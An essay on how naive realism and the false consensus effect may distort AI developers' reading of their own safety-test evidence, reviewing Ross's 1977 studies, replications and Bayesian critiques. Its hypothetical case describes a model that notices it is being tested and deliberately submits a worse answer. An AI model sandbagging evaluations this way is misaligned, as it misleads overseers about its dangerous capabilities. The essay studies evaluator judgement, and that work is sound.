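# Naive realism and the false consensus effect in how AI developers read their own safety evidence

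## How developers interpret safety tests, and what the psychology predicts

In social psychology, naive realism is the belief that one sees things as they are, and that other reasonable, informed people will therefore agree. The false consensus effect is the tendency for people who hold a view or make a choice to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who do not. Lee Ross, a psychologist at Stanford University, and his colleagues described the false consensus effect in 1977 and naive realism in the 1990s.

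Much of the research on naive realism and the false consensus effect deals with students or political opponents, but the findings also bear on AI company staff who test their own models for dangerous abilities and then decide what the results mean. Their safety evidence consists of the test scores, transcripts, expert opinions and staff reports that help them judge whether a model is safe enough to use. No published experiment appears to have tested either effect among these staff, so applying the psychology to them means arguing from studies of other people and from the documents that AI companies publish.

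### From a score to a release decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a new model ten tasks that stand in for hard stages of building a biological weapon, and the model fails seven. In the transcript of one failure (the full record of what the model wrote and did), the model drafts a partly correct answer, remarks that the task looks like an exercise, deletes the draft and submits a worse answer. Nobody at the company disputes these facts, but they still have to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

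The developers first need to know whether they tested the model hard enough. The seven failures show only what the model did under one set of conditions. It might have done better with more elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability. If the model has a 10 percent chance of solving one of the failed tasks on any single try, it will probably fail the first time, but its chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Someone has to judge whether one attempt or twenty is closer to what a determined user would do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling (keeping the best of many attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before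 it answers). The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. That may well have been right, but the company made this judgment without the scores those techniques would have produced.

Ten tasks is also a small sample. If they are a random draw from all tasks of that kind, three successes are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. There is a standard formula for that range, but no comparable one for how much to widen it in case the model was not really trying.

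The odd transcript matters because of that possibility. One evaluator thinks the model got confused and its remark about exercises echoes the textbooks in its training data, so the score stands at three out of ten. Another thinks the remark shows that the model knew it was being tested and did badly on purpose. On that reading, the score means very little, because the other six failures may be deliberate too. Developers do recognise the general problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the chance that models notice tests more often than the company believes, but this doesn't settle what happened in this transcript.

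Next, someone must compare the result with a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy tied each threshold to required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The wording of a threshold can therefore matter a great deal. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold covers systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Whether a model that solves three stand-in tasks out of ten helps significantly depends on which three it solves, how much a novice could have found without it, and what one takes "significantly" to mean.

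Careful drafting closes some of these gaps. In a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic defines a "small number" of world-leading specialists as, for instance, hundreds. Other wording still leaves room for interpretation, such as the threshold for automated AI research, which depends in part on whether it is "plausible" that a doubling in the pace of progress is "substantially attributable" to automation. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 because the phrase could have meant doubling either progress in AI abilities or the productivity of researchers, and twice the research input need not produce twice the progress. Two months earlier, the company had written that ruling out its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Informed readers can also disagree about whether a model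 has crossed a threshold. METR, an independent evaluation group, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold.

Developers then report their conclusions in several kinds of document. A system card, which accompanies a new model, reports the model's tests and what the developer concluded from them. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose; Anthropic issues one every three to six months. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The formats overlap. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, is organized into numbered claims, much as a safety case is, with verdicts such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

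Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts assess the risks and draft the risk report, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The same officer makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The policy requires external review, in which people outside the company assess its evidence and reasoning, only in certain circumstances, such as when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic says it asks for strong arguments because it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that, under this approach, people may disagree greatly about what good risk assessment looks like.

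The executives may see the invented result only as a single sentence, "The model does not significantly help novices." A reassured evaluator could write that in good faith, but an alarmed one with the same ten scores and transcript could just as sincerely write that the test was uninformative and the release should wait.

### Construal, naive realism and false consensus

Psychologists call a person's interpretation of a situation or result a construal. It includes details the person fills in, such as what the model was trying to do when it deleted its draft. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) distinguished two insights about construal. The familiar one is that people respond to a situation as they understand it, and their understandings vary. The less familiar one is that people do not fully notice that their own construal is subjective,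 so they allow too little for its uncertainty when they explain or predict what others do.

Naive realism is the name for that blindness. (Philosophers use the same term for a theory of perception, which is a separate matter.) Ross and Andrew Ward set out its three tenets in 1996, and Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, restated them in substance as follows:

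1. I see objects and events as they are.
2. Other reasonable people with the same information will see them the same way, or at any rate ought to.
3. If they do not, the explanation lies in something about them, such as their character or a bias.

According to *Are You a Naïve Realist?* (Weisz and Stamper, *Nautilus*, 2022), naive realists expect reasonable people who disagree with them to change their minds once they hear the real facts.

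The tenets of naive realism do no harm when people do see the same thing. In You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of a podcast interview, Ross gave the example of an oak tree. Two people looking at one will agree that it is an oak and that it has acorns. They may have quite different notions of what a bigot is, yet calling someone a bigot feels just like calling an oak an oak. Much of the vocabulary of AI safety is open to the same kind of disagreement. Evaluators will mostly agree on whether "the model failed seven tasks", but they may differ on whether "the model was confused", "the model was deceiving us" or "this is significant help", even if all four feel equally factual to an evaluator who has spent a week with the transcripts.

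According to Ross, naive realists know that education and experience shaped their views, but they count their own experience as a source of insight and other people's as a source of bias. An evaluator may believe that ten years in AI labs taught her to tell confusion from deception, while a critic may believe those years have left her too biased to do so.

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) describes a relative effect, in which people who hold a view think it is more common than people who reject it do. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but he thinks it less deviant than they do. An evaluator can therefore show the effect while knowing that she is in a minority. If she reads a transcript as deception and guesses that 30 percent of her colleagues agree, while those who read it as confusion guess that only 10 percent see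 deception, their estimates fit the pattern. The pattern alone does not prove that anyone reasoned badly, because one's own reaction is some evidence of how others react. Psychologists reserve the term "truly false consensus effect" for projection beyond what a sound statistical inference from one's own view would justify.

Construal is one explanation for the pattern. Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would let a supermarket use a filmed remark of theirs in a commercial. To answer, students had to imagine the interviewer and the setting, and those details influenced both their own choice and their guess about what others would choose. The same could happen with a transcript. An evaluator who pictures the model as muddled will call its behaviour harmless and expect her colleagues to agree, overlooking that they may picture the model differently. *Differential construal and the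 false consensus effect* (1990), by Thomas Gilovich, supports this account with the finding that the effect is larger for questions that leave more room for interpretation.

People are overconfident when they are surer of their judgments than their accuracy warrants. The word is also used in other ways, and Collins, in *Overconfident about overconfidence*, follows Don Moore and Paul Healy in separating "overprecision" (too much faith in the accuracy of one's estimates) from "overestimation" (too high a view of one's own performance) and "overplacement" (too high a view of one's performance compared with others'). Overprecision is the relevant kind when an evaluator interprets a test. She may be modest about her own abilities and still be far too sure what a transcript means.

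### Three errors, and how one feeds another

Suppose the reassured evaluator is 95 percent sure that the transcript shows plain confusion, and expects nine in ten colleagues to agree. She could be making any of three errors, each of which can occur without the others. Her reading is wrong if the model underperformed on purpose. She is too certain if the evidence supports only 70 percent confidence, even if the model really was confused. And she has overestimated agreement if only five in ten colleagues share her reading, whatever the model was doing.

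A wrong reading, overconfidence and a mistaken estimate of agreement also need different checks. To show that the reading was wrong, someone has to find out what the model was doing, and that may never become clear. Showing overconfidence takes a run of judgments with known outcomes, since a single wrong judgment made with 95 percent confidence might be the one in twenty expected to fail. To find out how many colleagues agree, a company only has to ask them separately, before they have talked. This is the only one of the three checks that it could finish in an afternoon, without settling any question about the model.

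The misjudged agreement matters because people treat agreement as evidence, and with good reason. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds, and readers of her skill are right 70 percent of the time. Her own reading moves the odds to 7 to 3. If two independent colleagues reach the same reading, each multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, giving (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so her confidence may properly rise from 70 to 93 percent. If she instead assumes the two colleagues would agree and counts that as evidence, she reaches the same 93 percent with no new information, because she has based their imagined readings on her own. She also has less reason to ask them, so she is less likely to discover a disagreement that might have corrected her. Her confidence may in turn increase the agreement she assumes, since by the second tenet, the plainer a thing seems to her, the more people she will expect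 to see it. This link between assumed agreement and confidence is an inference, and the arithmetic shows only how large the distortion could get if evaluators reason this way.

### Five predictions

The five predictions below about how people interpret safety tests are inferences from the theory, not findings about AI developers.

1. Evaluators' estimates of agreement will follow their own reading. Of two evaluators with the same transcript, the one who sees confusion will expect more colleagues to see confusion than the one who sees deception will. The gap should be wider for a question like "is this concerning?" than for "did the model delete its draft?". If both groups gave the same estimates, the prediction would fail. It applies to colleagues whose opinions the evaluator does not yet know. Where people know that two camps exist, Robinson and colleagues found that they more often exaggerate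 the distance between them.

2. Evaluators' confidence will make no allowance for having misread the situation. They may report the statistical range of 7 to 65 percent with great care and still take for granted that the model was trying and that the tasks measured the right thing. The theory locates the missing uncertainty in those assumptions. An evaluator who had already allowed for other construals would have little reason to become less sure when a colleague lists them.

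3. Evaluators will put dissent down to misunderstanding, ignorance or interest. Faced with a critical outside review, a developer's staff will think first that the reviewers lacked context. Sometimes they will be right, since outsiders often do see less; the prediction concerns the explanation people reach for before they have checked. Ross told You Are Not So Smart that in 40 years of bringing together opponents from Northern Ireland and the Middle East, he had never heard anyone ask for a meeting in order to have their own errors put right. They came to explain how things really were. That is one man's recollection, and of bitter conflicts, but the habit it describes is the one to look for.

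4. Evaluators will admit bias in general but not in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot: people see bias in others' judgment more readily than in their own. Pronin and colleagues trace it partly to introspection. People who wonder whether they are biased look inward and find only sound reasons, because the processes that bias judgment mostly run outside awareness. When other people report the same clean result, they are less impressed. An evaluator may therefore agree that evaluators are prone to wishful thinking, and even that she has been guilty of it before, while exempting the verdict she is signing today.

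5. Evaluators' reports will omit interpretive steps that seem obvious to them. Nobody writes down an assumption that they experience as a plain fact. A system card might give the score and the conclusion but not the judgment, somewhere in between, that the odd transcript showed confusion. The ambiguous phrase about two years of progress fits the pattern, since it was readers who pointed out to Anthropic that the wording needed clarifying, after publication. It is weak evidence, because all drafters miss ambiguities. Omissions in a safety report can also come from trade secrecy, legal advice or a wish to keep the thing short, and the prediction gains support only where none of these would account for the gap.

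All five predictions concern how certain people will be, and none implies that they will be optimistic. They also predict that an evaluator who is convinced the model deceived its testers will expect others to see it, give too little thought to the possibility that she misread the transcript, and suspect that her calmer colleagues are influenced by the share price. Robinson and colleagues found the same pattern on both sides of the American abortion debate, where partisans thought their own views were less driven by ideology than those of their opponents and even their allies. The predictions apply to outside critics of AI companies too. If developers' published readings turn out to lean toward reassurance, something else must explain it, and commercial interest is the obvious candidate. Naive realism would explain only why developers are so sure of those readings.

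## Campus experiments on assumed agreement

The prediction that evaluators' own reading of the evidence will influence how much agreement they expect comes from four studies of Stanford undergraduates that Ross and colleagues published in 1977. The students were deciding what they themselves would do, which differs from interpreting a safety test, but the method is simple enough for an AI company to copy. Researchers record each person's choice, ask everyone what percentage of their peers would choose each option, and compare the estimates of people who chose differently.

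### Four stories and a sandwich board

In the first study, 320 students each read one of four short stories, with 80 students per story. Each story ended in a choice between two options. In the supermarket story, a man in a business suit gets you to praise the store, then reveals that he has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so the footage can be used in a commercial. The other three stories concerned a term paper (write it alone, or in a team of three who share a grade), a speeding ticket with several wrong details (pay the $20 fine by mail, or contest it in court) and a referendum on money for space exploration. Students first estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, then said which they would choose themselves.

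Students who would sign the release estimated that 75.6 percent of their peers would sign it, while those who would refuse estimated 57.3 percent. The difference went the same way in all four stories. On average, students who chose the first option thought 65.7 percent of others would choose it, while those who chose the second thought 48.5 percent would choose the first.

The second study used questions about the students themselves instead of stories. Eighty students placed themselves in one of two categories on 35 items, such as shy or not shy, and brown bread or white, and estimated how many college students in general belonged in each. One item, on President Nixon's removal from office, became unusable during the study. On 32 of the remaining 34, people in a category thought it more common than people outside it did, and the two reversals were trivial. But many of the differences were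 small, and only 11 were significant at the 1 percent level. Items on everyday activities, such as playing tennis once a week, produced no significant differences. The clearest results came from predictions about politics. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63.3 percent of their fellow students expected it too, while those who did not expect it estimated 34.6 percent.

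Questionnaire answers may differ from what people actually do, so Ross and colleagues ran the last two studies as a pair. In the third, 104 students imagined being asked in an experiment to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to record people's comments. They could refuse and still get their course credit. In the fourth, an experimenter made the same request to 80 students in person, and they ticked a box to agree or refuse before estimating what others would do. Across the two signs, students who agreed in the real situation estimated that 62.2 percent would comply, while those who refused estimated 33.0 percent. The estimates in the hypothetical study were almost the same, at 61.4 and 30.4 percent.

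| Choice | Students who made it | Their estimate of how many would | Estimate by students who chose otherwise | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the supermarket release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Write the term paper alone | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Vote for a space program cutback | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (imagined) | 53% | 64.6% | 31.2% | 33.4 |
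| Wear "Repent" (imagined) | 51% | 58.3% | 29.7% | 28.6 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real) | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 |
| Wear "Repent" (real) | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 |

### Why the effect is relative

In the row for the real "Eat at Joe's" sign, 28 of the 40 students asked to wear it agreed, or 70 percent. Those who agreed guessed that 60.8 percent would, which was about nine points too low. They still showed the false consensus effect, because those who refused guessed an even lower percentage.

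The size of the effect is the gap between the two camps' average estimates, here 60.8 − 43.3, or 17.5 points. The calculation does not use the true figure of 70 percent, so the effect can appear when both camps guess too low, as they did here, or when both guess too high. The gap alone shows only that at least one of the averages is wrong.

Descriptions of the effect often omit this point. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, define it as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, and even Ross and colleagues used similar wording when they introduced their second study. But Brian Mullen and colleagues, who pooled the early research in 1985, wrote that the hypothesis has "no direct bearing" on whether people overestimate or underestimate the actual consensus (quoted in the erratum *Correction to Footnote 9/10*).

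Compared with the actual figures, the smaller camp's estimate of its own support was too high in all four stories and in the real "Eat at Joe's" condition, by between 8 and 34 percentage points. For example, the 20 percent of students who wanted to write the term paper in a group thought that 54.1 percent would want the same. Three of the five larger camps underestimated their support. Some of this is arithmetic, since a guess near one half will be too high for a minority and too low for a majority. Still, if the pattern carried over to an AI company, the few evaluators with an unpopular reading of a transcript would misjudge their support the most, whether that reading was alarming or reassuring.

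### Judging people who chose differently

Ross and colleagues also asked what students thought of people who had made each choice. In the supermarket story, students rated the typical signer and the typical refuser for shyness, cooperativeness, trust and adventurousness. Each scale ran from −50 to +50, and zero meant there was no reason to think the person differed from the average. The researchers added up how far the ratings were from zero in either direction, so a high total meant strong and confident conclusions about someone's character.

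Students tended to draw stronger conclusions about people unlike themselves. Those who preferred group papers gave ratings totaling 100.9 for the typical person who would write alone, but only 46.8 for the typical person who shared their preference. Students who preferred to write alone rated both types about equally, at 66.4 and 66.6, so this finding too is about a difference between the two groups of students. The pattern was clear in the supermarket and term paper stories and weak in the other two.

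In the study that actually asked students to wear a sandwich board, students rated two supposed earlier participants and saw a short list of each one's likes and dislikes, which the researchers had made up. Even with this extra information, students who had refused to wear the sign drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused, with totals of 139.7 and 106.8 over eight traits. Students who had agreed to wear it gave totals of 120.1 for the person who agreed and 125.3 for the one who refused.

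One possible reason a person's own choice affects their view of a stranger's character is that it changes their estimate of how many others would choose the same. A person who thinks that hardly anyone would wear the sign will find a wearer peculiar and look for an explanation in the wearer's personality. To test this, Ross and colleagues controlled statistically for each student's consensus estimate. The effect of the student's own choice on the character ratings remained significant in the supermarket and term paper stories, but not in the other two stories or in either sandwich board study. Mistaken ideas about what is common may therefore account for a good part of the character judgments, although the analysis cannot establish which came first. A student might equally have decided that only an exhibitionist would wear the sign, and then guessed that exhibitionists were rare.

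This bears on the prediction that evaluators will attribute dissent to something about the dissenter. An evaluator who believes that one colleague in ten would see deception in a transcript would naturally wonder what is unusual about the one who does. If half of them would in fact see it, she is trying to explain a peculiarity that doesn't exist, and she can make this mistake without feeling any hostility.

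### Where the assumption of agreement comes from

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes and did not claim to have decided between them. One is that people want to think their choices are sensible responses to a situation and reveal nothing odd about them. They might therefore inflate their estimates of agreement, misreport their own choices or change their behaviour to fit in. Misreporting cannot explain the real sandwich board study, where students had to commit themselves to a choice. Conforming to what they expected of others might explain it, but they would have had to either take an embarrassing walk around campus or disappoint the experimenter. The studies could not detect inflated estimates. Later evidence counts against one version of the motive account, in which people adjust their estimates to make a choice they have already made look normal. The effect should then be larger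 when people choose before they estimate, but according to Zubrod and colleagues, Mullen's team found no support for this when they pooled the research.

Selective exposure can produce false consensus without any such wish, because people spend their time with others who resemble them and so base their guesses on a lopsided sample. In an experiment by Luzsa and Mayr (2021), summarised by Zubrod and colleagues, people who saw news feeds full of opinions like their own overestimated public support for those opinions, though participants with a strong interest in the topic were more sceptical. In *False Consensus About False Consensus*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking and belief in God, and had them estimate how common each was among adults they regularly met and in the United States as a whole. When people with a characteristic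 and people without it gave different estimates for their social circles, their estimates for the country differed in much the same way (a correlation of 0.89). That fits selective exposure, but the participants were also guessing about their own circles and may have projected their views there too.

Galesic and colleagues also found that the wording of the question can shrink or reverse the effect. They explain this with a model in which people count the acquaintances who fit a category but fail to recall some of them. Suppose that half of everyone's acquaintances smoke and that people recall 80 percent of those they try to count. Smokers asked only about smokers will say 40 percent. Non-smokers asked only about non-smokers will also say 40 percent, which implies that 60 percent of people smoke. Smokers then appear to think smoking is less common than non-smokers think it is, although both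 groups know the same mix of people. When researchers ask everyone for both percentages and require them to add up to 100, as Ross and colleagues did, both groups say 50 percent because they forget the same share of each category. A company testing its own evaluators would do well to ask for both percentages.

One remaining explanation is that people can recall or picture their own choice more easily than the opposite one, and may take that ease as a sign that the choice is common. The other is construal, or how people interpret a situation, which applies to real situations as well as written ones like the supermarket story. A student who expected ridicule on the walk around campus and thought the experimenter's wishes trivial was likely to refuse the sign and to assume that others would too, while a student with the opposite priorities would agree and expect others to agree.

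Of these explanations, the last matters most for safety tests, because readers have to fill in so much of a transcript themselves. Gilovich's *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* is the main test of it. He gave some people a general version of a question and others a specific one, and the general version produced the larger effect. In another study, people who made different choices had interpreted the options differently, in ways that matched what they chose. When he led people to interpret the options in the same way, they tended to choose alike. Together, these results make a good case that differences in construal produce some of the effect, which is all Gilovich claimed.

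The 1977 data only partly fit this account. The question "are you frequently depressed?" is open to interpretation and produced a significant difference, while "Do you play tennis once a week?" leaves little to interpret and did not. But the question about a woman on the Supreme Court produced one of the largest gaps in the study even though it was precisely worded. Students still had to imagine the next ten years of American politics to answer it. Precise wording may likewise help less than AI developers hope if evaluators agree on what a threshold means but imagine different models or users when they apply it.

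### Replications

Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies. The average effect corresponded to a correlation of 0.31 between people's own choices and their estimates of what others would choose, which is moderate by the standards of psychology. The effect varied with the number of choices people had to make and with whether they chose or estimated first.

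The largest replication, *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), repeated two of the original stories. It measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. On that scale, a correlation of 0.31 is roughly 0.65 if the camps are of equal size. In the supermarket story, with 7,205 participants, signers estimated on average that 69.19 percent of people would sign, and refusers estimated 43.35 percent. This gives a d of 1.18, compared with 0.99 in the original. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen signer would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen refuser about 80 percent of the time. In the speeding ticket story, with 7,827 participants, the average estimates were 72.48 and 48.76 percent, and d was 0.95, up from 0.80.

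These results are impressive because several other effects nearly vanished in the same project. In one earlier experiment, people judged a manager more powerful when a longer line on the organization chart separated him from his team. The effect size fell from 0.55 to 0.03 in the project's repeat of the experiment with 7,890 people.

The size of the false consensus effect depends on who takes part. Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, gave the supermarket and term paper stories to 52 European American and 49 Korean students. In the supermarket story, the gap between the camps was 8.87 points among the Americans and 39.26 among the Koreans. The samples were small, so neither figure is precise, but the Korean gap was also larger in the term paper story. On a separate list of 13 items, Koreans showed larger effects than Americans for political expectations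 and personal problems, and smaller ones for personality traits. None of these numbers can safely be taken as an estimate for the staff of an AI company.

Choi and Cha also compared the students' guesses with their actual choices. The American answers to the term paper story show again that the false consensus effect has little to do with thinking oneself in the majority. The nearly two-thirds of Americans who preferred to write alone guessed that 55 percent of their peers would vote for group papers, while those who wanted group papers guessed 69 percent. Both groups overestimated the appeal of group work, but the effect still appeared because those who wanted it gave the higher estimate.

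Researchers have also found false consensus outside hypothetical stories. Data Colada, a blog on behavioural research, describes a study of real grocery purchases in which 42 percent of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers thought that 69 percent of others had bought it, while non-buyers thought 29 percent had. *A Replication Of Stern, West, And Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* (2021) reports that liberals, moderates and conservatives in a sample of 1,005 all overestimated agreement within their own group, whereas the original study had found that liberals underestimated it. Furnas and LaPira (2024), whose work Zubrod and colleagues also summarise, found that the views lobbyists and journalists attributed to the public systematically reflected their own, although people in those jobs have more reason than most to know what the public thinks.

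### Choosing for oneself and interpreting evidence

The participants in these experiments did not have to interpret evidence. Whether to wear a sandwich board has no right answer, so two students who chose differently may have misjudged each other, but neither choice was wrong. But when two evaluators disagree about whether a model failed a task on purpose, they cannot both be right.

The political predictions in the second study came closest to the situation of developers reading safety evidence, because they could turn out to be right or wrong. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within the decade were proved right in 1981. But Ross and colleagues gave the students no common evidence to interpret, and they were interested in how many people held each expectation, not in whether it was sound.

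In an AI company, competent colleagues can see an evaluator's grounds for her reading of a transcript, so some gap between the two camps' estimates of agreement would be reasonable. The campus experiments do not show how large that gap should be. The 1977 studies also did not measure how sure students were of their own choices, so they do not show whether assuming agreement makes people more confident. That added confidence is what would do harm in a release decision.

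The students were also guessing the opinions of their peers in general, whom they could not consult. Evaluators know many of the colleagues whose opinions they are guessing, and have heard some of them argue. That familiarity could make their estimates more accurate, or it could lead evaluators to rely on a sample of people who mostly think as they do.

In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson report experiments with laypeople and judges on disputes over whether an event fits the language of a contract. Evaluators face a similar question when they must decide whether three solved tasks out of ten amount to "significant help". Parties who disagree about a contract can take the dispute to an independent court, whereas under Anthropic's policy the person who settles what a threshold means works for the company.

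## When assuming agreement is a statistical error

Many psychologists saw gaps like the 18-point difference between the two camps in the 1977 supermarket story as a sign of poor reasoning. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, and Robyn Dawes, in a 1989 paper, argued instead that people who answer a question differently have good reason to give different estimates of how common each answer is. If so, an evaluator who expects colleagues to share her reading of a transcript may be reasoning soundly, depending on how much agreement she assumes.

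### One's own answer as a sample of one

Dawes restated his case in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999) with an example in which two people guess the share of blue chips in a bag of red and blue ones. One draws a blue chip and the other a red one. The person who drew blue should then estimate a higher share of blue chips than the person who drew red. If one draw made no difference to their estimates, a second would make none either, and by the same logic neither would a sample of 100,000. A person's own choice is like a single draw, a sample of one from a population she belongs to.

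Critics replied that a person's own choice is not a random sample. Dawes asked why a student's own choice should reveal any more or less about Stanford students than the previous participant's. Critics also noted that people's estimates err toward their own answers, but estimates from properly drawn samples also err toward the sample. Someone who weighs five students to estimate the average weight at a college will guess too high if the five happen to be heavy, even though there is nothing wrong with the method.

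How big a gap this justifies depends on what people knew beforehand. Statisticians often describe such knowledge with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which in effect treats a person as having already seen *a* people choose one option and *b* people choose the other. Her own choice adds one more observation. If she would sign the release, she should expect a share of (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) to sign. If she would refuse, she should expect a/(a + b + 1). Two people who differ only in their own answer should therefore differ by

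1/(a + b + 1).

With a uniform prior, where every share from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely, a and b are both 1. The signer should estimate 67 percent and the refuser 33 percent, a gap of 33 points before rounding. The more people know beforehand, the smaller the gap should be.

The 18-point supermarket gap fits a prior worth about four and a half observations. Solving for a and b separately gives a starting expectation that 70 percent would sign, close to the 66 percent of students who said they would. The published averages are therefore what we would expect from students who knew a little about each other and reasoned perfectly. This doesn't show that they did reason perfectly, but since some prior can fit almost any gap, the gap alone cannot prove an error either. Even the 40-point gap for the real "Repent" sign, which exceeds what a uniform prior allows, fits a prior worth one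 and a half observations. Such a prior would suit someone who thought that either nearly everybody or nearly nobody would wear the sign, which is an odd but coherent view.

Dawes also showed that projection can improve accuracy. In his example, one of three people agrees with a first statement, and the other two agree with a second. Someone who ignores her own answers and guesses 50 percent for both statements has a mean squared error of 1/36. If everyone instead guesses 5/9 for a statement they agree with and 4/9 for one they reject, the mean squared error across the three people is 2/81, about 11 percent lower. The person in the minority does worse than if she had guessed 50 percent, but she can't know that she is in the minority. When Dawes presented this, colleagues accepted the arithmetic but said it held only because each person made up a third of the group. He answered that the correlation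 between single answers and overall percentages does not depend on the size of the group.

Real predictions support Dawes to some extent. He reports that Oregon students who guessed how most Berkeley students had answered a personality questionnaire were quite accurate when they predicted the same answer as their own, but not at all accurate when they predicted the opposite. Hoch found that 65 percent of his participants would have predicted other people's attitudes better if they had given their own more weight.

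An evaluator's reading of a transcript differs from these examples because it can be right or wrong. Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* gives a model that suits this case. Each person receives a private signal about the true state of the world that is correct with probability p. Two people receive the same signal if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If evaluators are right 70 percent of the time, each should expect 58 percent of colleagues to share their reading. An evaluator who sees confusion should therefore expect 58 percent of colleagues to see it too, while one who sees deception should expect 42 percent to see confusion, a difference of 16 points.

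The reassured evaluator in the earlier example was 95 percent sure of her reading and expected nine in ten colleagues to share it. Vanberg's formula gives 90.5 percent for p = 0.95, so her estimate of agreement follows from her confidence, provided that both readings were equally likely at the outset and her colleagues are as reliable as she thinks she is. If the evidence supports only 70 percent confidence, she has overestimated agreement by more than 30 points, and the whole error comes from overconfidence in her own reading.

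*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) similarly assumes that people predict others' answers by rough Bayesian calculation, and that a person's opinion and prediction come from the same private information. Projection is then useful data for working out the correct answer from many people's judgments.

### Testing for too much projection

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accepted that some projection is sound and set out to measure the excess. Their test requires many statements for which the researchers know the actual percentage of people who agree. For each statement, they subtract that percentage from a person's estimate of it, then check whether these errors are higher for the statements the person agrees with than for those she rejects.

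Suppose that 70 percent of filmgoers like actors A and B, and 30 percent like C and D. A woman who likes A, B and C might guess 80 percent for each of those three and 20 percent for D. Her errors are 10, 10, 50 and −10 points, and their correlation with her own preferences is 0.66, so she has projected too much. If she guessed 60 percent for A, B and C and 40 percent for D, the correlation would be −0.17, and she would have projected too little. A good reasoner who is in an unusual minority can fail this test, so the results should be averaged over many people. In Dawes's example of three people, the errors cancel exactly.

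In the first experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and estimated how many people in general would agree. The researchers warned one group about the false consensus effect and asked them to allow for it, gave a second group feedback by showing them the actual percentage after each estimate, did both for a third group, and did neither for a fourth. The correlation between students' own answers and the errors in their estimates averaged 0.16, and neither the warning nor the feedback reliably reduced it. Feedback reduced the average size of the errors from about 22 percentage points to 19, mainly by teaching students to avoid extreme estimates.

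The gaps in this experiment were small, averaging 9 to 13 points across the four groups. But the students' own answers were only weakly related to the actual percentages, so the justified gap was smaller still, about 6 points by a rough calculation from the published figures. It would have been about 10 if the students had been a random sample of American adults. Much of the excess may therefore have come from students who assumed they were typical adults. Krueger and Clement found that students with unrepresentative answers projected just as much as students with typical ones. Even so, projection made the students' estimates more accurate. The estimates were modestly accurate, and that accuracy almost disappeared once the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

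The other two experiments are harder to explain in that way. In one, 97 students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", estimated how many people would agree, and learned the answer of another person, supposedly chosen at random. When the two answers conflicted, they should have roughly cancelled out. But students who agreed with the statement still estimated on average that 59 percent of people would, while those who disagreed estimated 47 percent. The same students predicted almost perfectly how much the other person would project. They recognized the bias in someone else but left their own estimates nearly unchanged, as research on the bias blind spot would suggest.

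In the last experiment, students read about the Stanford sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, and finally 20. Krueger and Clement calculated that a single answer in a sample of 20 should change the estimate by about 4.5 points, so by then a student's own choice should hardly have mattered. But the gap between the estimates of students who would wear the sign and those who would not was still 14.9 points, down from 19.8 at the start.

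Some of this was reluctance to learn from samples. A separate group of students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, where their own preferences had no bearing. After 20 blue chips in a row, they said 84 percent on average, when the correct answer was 95. After one blue chip, three-quarters of them still said 50 percent, when the correct answer was 67. People who ignore a single chip are probably not doing careful Bayesian reasoning when they give so much weight to a single choice of their own. Dawes conceded that a truly false consensus effect could exist, in which people give their own response too much weight compared with another person's.

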